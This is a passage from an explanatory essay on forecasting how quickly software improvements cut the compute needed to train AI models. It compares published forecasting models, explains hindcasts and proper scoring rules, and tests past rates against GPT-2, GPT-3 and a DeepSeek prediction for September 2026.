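Only the last row matches a constant rate of 2× a year. A forecaster who extends the past rate implicitly assumes that research effort will keep growing quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty. This assumption makes little difference over three years, but over ten it can change the answer by a factor of almost 30. The exponents are also uncertain, and *GATE* allows $\phi$ to range from 0.1 to 1.

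In the full model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on chips, hardware research, software research and everything else to maximise people's long-run consumption. As AI automates more work, the economy grows and funds more hardware and software research. Hardware and software progress therefore tend to speed up together, even though the model has no explicit correlation between them.

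*GATE* also includes an opposing effect, in which rapidly expanding the world's stock of chips raises their price. With the default settings, buying enough chips in a year to equal half the existing stock costs 3.75 times as much per chip as it would without supply bottlenecks. An investment boom can therefore make compute more expensive, as in early 2026.

The ceiling on software gains is highly speculative. The largest possible gain from 2025 is 10^4 in the table of defaults but 10^5 in the accompanying text, and users can set it anywhere from 50 to 10^8. One argument for these figures is that software has gained about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. Comparisons with the human brain and with the theoretical minimum for image classification suggest a far higher limit.

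How a model approaches its ceiling matters as much as where the ceiling is. The Direct Approach hardly slows down until the projected gain gets close to the limit, whereas *GATE* starts slowing immediately. With a limit of 10,000× and a constant underlying rate, they turn the same projection into very different forecasts:

| Reduction with no limit | Direct Approach | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10× | 7.7× |
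| 100× | 99× | 37× |
| 1,000× | 950× | 130× |
| 10,000× | 6,300× | 340× |

For a short forecast, the Direct Approach has better support. Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown in language models up to 2023, so there is little reason to assume that one begins at the start of the forecast.

*GATE* produces one path for the software factor from each set of inputs, rather than a probability distribution. An optional extra adds uncertainty, but only about how much work AI will eventually automate. Users can load preset values, such as the 95th percentile for every input, but the result is not the 95th percentile of the forecast, for the same reason that multiplying endpoints gives too wide a range. To get a distribution, users have to draw the inputs at random and run the model many times.

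### When AI does the research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's framework to include the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. As AI automates more research tasks, research effort grows faster than the number of human researchers, so software and hardware progress accelerate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

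Adding this feedback made the median date for human-level AI ten years earlier, at 2043. When Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's later figures, the date became another 13 years earlier, at 2030. Correcting the inputs changed the date at least as much as adding the feedback did, even though the feedback was the more original part of the model.

Forecasters who model automated research still have to estimate the current pace from data, and these estimates change quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. This raises yearly growth in task length from 4.5× to 8× and 6.3× respectively. Their reasons included a new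 version of METR's measurements and results from three new models. Task length depends on training compute as well as software, so the revision doesn't translate directly into a faster rate of software progress.

### If compute growth slows

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software progress depends on experimental compute, so treating compute growth and software progress as separate multipliers can mislead. Under this model, a slowdown in compute growth matters even when forecasting a fixed capability, because it also slows the search for ways to reach that capability with less compute.

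Suppose compute growth slows from 3.3× a year to 1.8×, which is half the growth rate on a log scale. If software depends only on experimental compute, its growth rate also halves, from 3.5× a year to 1.9×. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that most of this adjustment happens within months at current growth rates.

They also consider a version in which human researchers matter. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%, and they conclude that their predictions would hardly change. For a fixed capability, however, the difference is larger. Task length suffers directly from smaller training runs, whereas the fixed capability is affected only through software. In this version, researchers have about two thirds of the influence on software progress, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. If hiring continues at that pace, the software growth rate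 falls by only about 28%:

| What software progress depends on | Annual factor after the slowdown | Reduction over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff (a separate multiplier) | 3.5× | 43× |
| Experimental compute and staff | 2.5× | 15× |
| Experimental compute only | 1.9× | 6.5× |

Whitfill and colleagues think hiring might slow too, because the same investment pays for both. The forecast would then be close to the last row.

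The starting rate of 3.5× a year is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. It comes from dividing by a slope estimated on only two model families, so it has the same long upper tail as the estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

A forecast that links software progress to compute growth also needs a distribution for compute growth, and published distributions can be too narrow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) needed a growth rate to predict how many models would exceed legal compute thresholds. One source gave 3.4× a year and another 6.3×. They weighted the lower estimate three times as heavily as the higher one, which produced an average of 4.1×, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The resulting 80% interval, about 3.5× to 4.7×, excludes both source estimates. A mixture of the two estimates would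 have kept the disagreement, and a linked forecast would then carry that disagreement into the software factor.

### The models compared

None of these forecasts treats better training data as a separate source of savings, although small-scale experiments suggest that data contributed more than model design. Cotra and the Direct Approach count the amount of data a model needs as part of the compute requirement. *GATE* leaves data out and warns that this could make its forecasts too optimistic if developers run short of data. The model by Whitfill and colleagues includes any gain from better data in the software rate.

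| | Cotra (2020) | Direct Approach (2023) | *GATE* (2025) | Whitfill and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software reduction over three years** | 2× to 2.8× | 6× (80% interval 2× to 73×) | 5× to 8× before the ceiling | 43×, or 6.5× to 15× if compute growth halves |
| **Independence** | Separate fixed trends | Separate random draws | Hardware and software linked by research spending | Software linked to compute growth |
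| **Tails** | No spread in the trends; very wide compute requirement | Heavy, with an infinite mean | One path for each set of inputs | One path; long upper tail in the estimated rate |
| **Caps on software** | Different for each anchor | Uncertain, median about 160,000× | 10^4 or 10^5 by default | None |
| **Caps on hardware** | 10^6 | 250× on gains from specialised chips | 10^5 by default | None |
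| **Training data** | Part of the compute requirement | Part of the compute requirement | Left out | Included in the software rate |

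## How can such a forecast be tested?

The published models' forecasts of how much software will reduce the compute needed over three years range from 2× to 43×, and only comparing them with outcomes can show which is closest. A forecaster can wait for the outcome or run a *hindcast*, which forecasts an already known outcome using only data from before its date.

A fair hindcast uses only what a forecaster could have known at the time. It needs the estimates of training compute that were available then, because researchers keep revising them. The choice of method also has to avoid hindsight. Someone in 2026 would naturally pick a language-model rate for a hindcast starting in 2020, because language models seem to have improved faster than image classifiers, but the best record available in 2020 was for image classifiers.

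The simplest check on a set of forecasts is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the 80% intervals. It should be close to 80%, but a small sample provides little evidence. With ten independent outcomes, a forecaster whose intervals have the right width has an 88% chance of getting seven or more inside them. A badly overconfident forecaster, whose intervals contain only half of all outcomes in the long run, still has a 17% chance. Measuring coverage to within ten percentage points takes about 60 independent outcomes.

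Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster can get almost exactly 80% coverage without making any useful forecasts, by answering "between 1× and a billion×" to eight questions out of ten and giving an extremely narrow range for the other two.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A *scoring rule* avoids this by rewarding a forecast for being narrow as well as for being right. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution $p$ but reports $q$. The expected gain from misreporting is

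$$\int p \ln q \, dx - \int p \ln p \, dx = \int p \ln\frac{q}{p}\, dx \le \int p\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) dx = 0,$$

because $\ln x$ is never greater than $x - 1$. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting $p$, and a rule with this property is called *proper*.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is also proper, and it is easy to calculate from simulated draws:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

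Here $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. A lower CRPS is better. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error.

As an example, take two lognormal forecasts of next year's software factor, both with a median of 10×. The narrow one has an 80% interval from 5× to 20×, and the wide one from 2× to 50×. The scores below use the natural logarithm of the factor for the logarithmic score and orders of magnitude for the CRPS:

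| Outcome | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12× | −0.36 | −1.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 40× | −3.59 | −1.76 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Both rules give the narrow forecast a better score if the outcome is 12× and the wide one a better score if it is 40×. The logarithmic score penalizes the narrow forecast much more heavily at 40×, because it depends on how much probability the forecast gave the outcome, whereas the CRPS depends on how far the outcome was from the forecast.

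The CRPS should be calculated on the logarithms of the reduction factors, because on the raw factors one outcome of 1,000× would outweigh dozens of outcomes near 5×. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem when used to compare two forecasts, since switching from raw factors to logarithms shifts both scores by the same amount. With either rule, a forecast's score is informative only when compared with that of a simple baseline, such as a forecast that last year's rate will continue.

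### Why AI supplies so few tests

The years from 2019 to 2026 contain five three-year periods that start a year apart, but neighbouring periods share two of their three years. If progress varied independently from year to year, the average error over the five periods would be as uncertain as the average of about two independent errors. If the main uncertainty is about a constant long-run rate, the five periods together provide little more than one test.

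Adding benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because the same models appear in all of them. Five of the twelve lines that Scher drew through the most efficient models end on the same day, 10 September 2025, presumably at the same model, so an error in that model's compute figure would distort all five. Farmer and Lafond could spread their hindcasts over 53 technologies, but that isn't possible here because AI software is a single technology.

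There are still too few outcomes to measure the coverage of forecasts of compute reduction, but a forecaster can check whether a published rate gives roughly the right answer in individual cases.

### Seven years of GPT-2

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600× between 2019 and January 2026, and hardware accounts for roughly 6× of that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates of software progress imply halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. Even the slowest of these rates, a halving every 8 months, gives 10.5 halvings over 84 months, or 1,450×. Multiplying by 6 for hardware gives a predicted reduction of 8,700×, more than fourteen times the actual one.

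| Halving time | Where the rate comes from | Software factor | Predicted fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 38× | 230× |
| 14 months | Slow end of the interval from Ho and colleagues | 64× | 380× |
| 8 months | Their central estimate | 1,450× | 8,700× |
| 6 months | Amodei's guess of 4× a year | 16,000× | 98,000× |

The observed 600× reduction corresponds to a halving time of 12.6 months, which is inside the published interval but close to its slow end. This supports the forecast only weakly, because the interval is so wide that its fast end, 4.5 months, implies a reduction of 2.5 million×.

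Comparing dollar costs also makes the published rate look more accurate than it is. Ho and colleagues estimated the fall in FLOP, but the 600× fall in cost is partly due to chips running closer to their peak speed. Karpathy's January run probably took 27 to 44 times fewer FLOP than GPT-2, while even the slow end of the interval implies a 64× reduction. The actual reduction would be that large only if OpenAI had run GPT-2 through its training text about 29 times, rather than the 12 to 20 times assumed in the estimate of 27 to 44.

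One defence of the 8-month rate is that it forecasts the *least* compute needed, which is hard to refute with what one enthusiast achieved on one server. By March 2026 Karpathy had cut the training time by another third, bringing the total fall in cost to about 890× at the same hourly price. If nearly all of this further cut came from using fewer FLOP, the software factor is now 40 to 66. More work would presumably raise it, but it would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach 1,450×.

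The gap has three plausible explanations. One is scale. The experiments that retrained old and new designs on small budgets found gains of about 1.6× a year, which compounds to 27× over seven years and fits the GPT-2 record well. The speedrun gave the same rate, but it isn't separate confirmation, because Karpathy says in his announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that many of nanochat's improvements came from modded-nanogpt, the speedrun's code.

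Another is the measure of capability. Ho and colleagues used the loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, while Karpathy had to match a score on 22 benchmarks. A change of measure can in principle matter this much. With halving times of 6 months for translation and 16 months for image classification, the reductions in compute would differ more than 400-fold after seven years.

Or the 8-month rate may be too high at any scale, which Whitfill's argument about differences between laboratories allows for. The rate is also an average over 2012 to 2023, so it includes gains from the Transformer, which GPT-2 already used. Those years overlap with four of the seven tested here, so this test is not a strict hindcast. A forecaster in 2020 would have had only the 16-month rate for image classifiers, which predicts a software factor of 38×. That prediction is very accurate, but for the wrong reason, and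 using the same rate for much larger models was one of the mistakes in Cotra's forecast.

Scale seems the most likely main cause, because controlled experiments found the same slow rate with similar compute budgets. Scoring GPT-2 and nanochat on the Wikipedia texts that Ho and colleagues used would help show whether the measure is a cause. Telling the effect of scale apart from an overestimated rate requires a larger target, and GPT-3 is the obvious choice.

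### Two checks against GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. In early 2024, an analyst writing on a discussion forum estimated that OpenAI could by then match it with 170 times fewer FLOP, or about 3.6× less each year. The estimate comes from multiplying the savings from individual techniques:

| Change since GPT-3 | Median saving |
|---|---|
| Updated Transformer design and training recipe | 2.5× |
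| Mixture of experts | 2.5× |
| Innovations that OpenAI has not published | 3.5× |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.0× |
| Better training data | 2.2× |

These medians multiply to 144×, and the analyst's simulation of the full distributions gave 170×. The analyst sensibly made each saving conditional on the ones above it, which reduces double counting, and left out anything that requires access to a better model. Small experiments had found a sixfold gain from the updated Transformer, but the analyst assumed only 2.5× because such gains often shrink at larger scale.

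Still, this is only a forecast, since nobody trained the model. The largest factor is a guess about secrets, and without it the total reduction falls to about 49×, or 2.6× a year. The estimate is at least cheap to test. A 170-fold reduction leaves 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as GPT-2 took. At the speed and hourly price of Karpathy's January run, one server would finish training in just over five days for about $3,000. That excludes failed attempts, which could cost much more.

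Anson Ho's post for Epoch AI compares two existing models, which is an advantage in testing a forecast. They are GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a model from August 2025 that took about as much compute to train but scores higher on MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the newer score. His range for the compute saving, 2× to 5× a year, compounds to about 30× to 3,000× over five years.

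GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b divide their training compute very differently between parameters and tokens. GPT-3 uses 175 billion parameters per token, while gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion, according to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-20b. Under the usual rule that training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, gpt-oss-20b could be trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens with the same compute as GPT-3, about fifty times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on.

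The range of 2× to 5× could be too low or too high. Later models in OpenAI's series had better software as well as more compute, so their scores overstate the effect of extra compute, which lowers the estimated saving. But gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before answering, may have learned from a larger model, and came out when MMLU had been public for years, all of which could raise the estimated saving.

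Both checks give faster progress than the 1.6× to 1.7× a year implied by GPT-2's FLOP, as scale dependence would produce. But one check is a calculation on paper and the other depends on a fitted curve, so neither is as strong evidence as a real retraining.

### A prediction for September 2026

The best test is a prediction that someone wrote down before the outcome. In December 2025 Scher made one about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from 29 September 2025. He gave its training compute as 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and its score as 65.9 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The commenter who had criticised his method answered with a forecast for the same quantity, the least training compute of any model scoring 65 by 29 September 2026:

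| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Commenter | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

A clean outcome would have distinguished Scher's and the commenter's forecasts from forecasts of a slower decline, but would have done little to distinguish them from each other. If the compute needed fell 3× a year, the minimum would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside the commenter's interval. If both forecasts are treated as lognormal, the commenter's gets the better logarithmic score for any outcome between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but its probability density is never more than 1.7 times Scher's.

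The date has passed, and the outcome is still unclear. Artificial Analysis revised the index at least six times during the year in which the commenter had assumed it would behave predictably. Version 3.0, in use when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out, combined ten tests. By late September 2026, only three of them remained. Together they made up a quarter of the total weight, and all three had changed in content or grading. Version 5.0, from October, dropped those three as well.

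Scores fell sharply when version 4.0 arrived in January 2026, with the best models dropping from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 32.9 in Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a copy from the version 4.0 period, and 25.4 in LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*. The highest score of any model was 61 at the end of May, according to LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Taken literally, the question then has no answer, because no model had reached 65.

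The old score of 65 can be converted to the new version only approximately, because the two versions rank some models differently. A straight line through DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the best models of January puts it at about 41. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on version 3.0, well below DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 35 in its April 2026 comparison, slightly above DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

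The starting point looks wrong too. LLMBase lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's results on the ten original tests, and their plain average is 57, not 65.9. Its successor, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 66 on version 3.0, but Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* dates that model to 1 December 2025. Scher probably paired the later model's score with the earlier model's date and compute. The forecasts are still usable, because they specify a score, a deadline and an amount of compute. But if DeepSeek V3.2 took about as much compute as its predecessor, the central forecasts cover ten months instead of twelve, and the equivalent yearly fall is about 22× for the commenter and 37× for Scher.

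### What would settle it

Many models have surely passed a score of 65 on the old version. In April 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 54 on version 4.0, far above any reasonable conversion of the old 65. But Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, and the question concerns the model that reaches that level with the least training compute. That model will be small, trained with perhaps a few times 10^23 FLOP, and two facts about it are missing.

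Testing the forecast requires, among other things, a comparable score. Artificial Analysis says it keeps copies of its evaluation datasets, so it could run the ten original tests on recent small models. Current listings are not enough, since only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had an official version 5.0 score in early November 2026.

The other is the training compute of those small models. Without it, even a perfect set of scores can't identify the winner. For comparison, gpt-oss-20b took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2025. The commenter's central forecast therefore implies that, within about a year, somebody would use about that much compute to train a model that reaches the old 65.

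Epoch AI's capability index could avoid the problem of changing tests because it is designed to place different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144 on this index. The model ranked 10th of 142 on release and now ranks 100th of 242, so about a hundred models are candidates for "as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp". However, this is an easier target than the one in the forecasts if the model's true starting score was 57, and the candidates' compute is still unknown.

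Future forecasts of this kind should specify the version of the index and who will rerun it if the company stops running that version. They should also specify whose compute estimates count and how the forecast will be judged if there are none.

### Errors in the outcome

Even when a prediction resolves cleanly, the outcome is itself an estimate. Suppose outsiders know a model's training compute only to within ×/÷3, as an 80% interval. If $\sigma$ is the log standard deviation of the forecast and $\sigma_m$ that of the measurement error, the measured outcome will scatter around the forecast median with a log standard deviation of

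$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_m^2}.$$

For a forecast as wide as the commenter's, this rises from 1.10 to 1.39. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then appear to have 69% coverage instead of 80%. Widening the forecast by the measurement error before scoring it corrects for this, and the underlying forecast stays the same.

This correction assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, which isn't true when the outcome is the lowest compute among many models. If ten models reached the score with the same true compute, and outsiders estimated each to within a factor of three, the lowest estimate would typically be almost four times too low, and the record would show a saving that never happened. So checking the compute of the model that appears to have used the least is more useful than adding models to the comparison.

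Scores also contain errors. Test questions can leak, and Epoch AI warns that small changes in prompts or settings can alter results significantly. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a score by 10 points, then a 3-point gain from leaked questions would look as if progress had halved the compute needed. Rerunning the old tests on new models would make this worse, because the questions have been public for longer. Changes in grading cause smaller shifts. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading models in August 2026, scores for the same tested models rose slightly. A month later it gave programs in one coding test five minutes to run instead of one, because it had been failing code that was correct but slow.

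Testing a forecast against a distilled model requires deciding how much of the teacher model's compute to count. Suppose a laboratory trains a small model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a large one that took 3.8 × 10^24. The compute needed fell 13-fold if only the small model counts, but rose slightly if both do. If a hundred small models share the same teacher and each is assigned a hundredth of its compute, the reduction is 11-fold. An estimate of what a newcomer with access to a strong model can do should leave out the teacher's compute, but an estimate of what a country without such access would need should include all of it.

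V3.2-Exp, the starting model in the September prediction, has the same ambiguity. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model and distilled five specialist models into it, as *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* describes. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was distilled from another. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, sees some chance that even OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

Even if every model suspected of distillation were excluded, differences between developers' training recipes would still distort the comparisons. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of models from 2021 and 2023, none of which used distillation or text aimed at the benchmarks. It finds a more than tenfold difference in compute at equal scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Switching from one developer's recipe to another's can evidently change the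 compute needed by as much as one to two years of progress at the faster published rates. A test based on one pair of models may therefore measure the difference between two developers more than progress over time.
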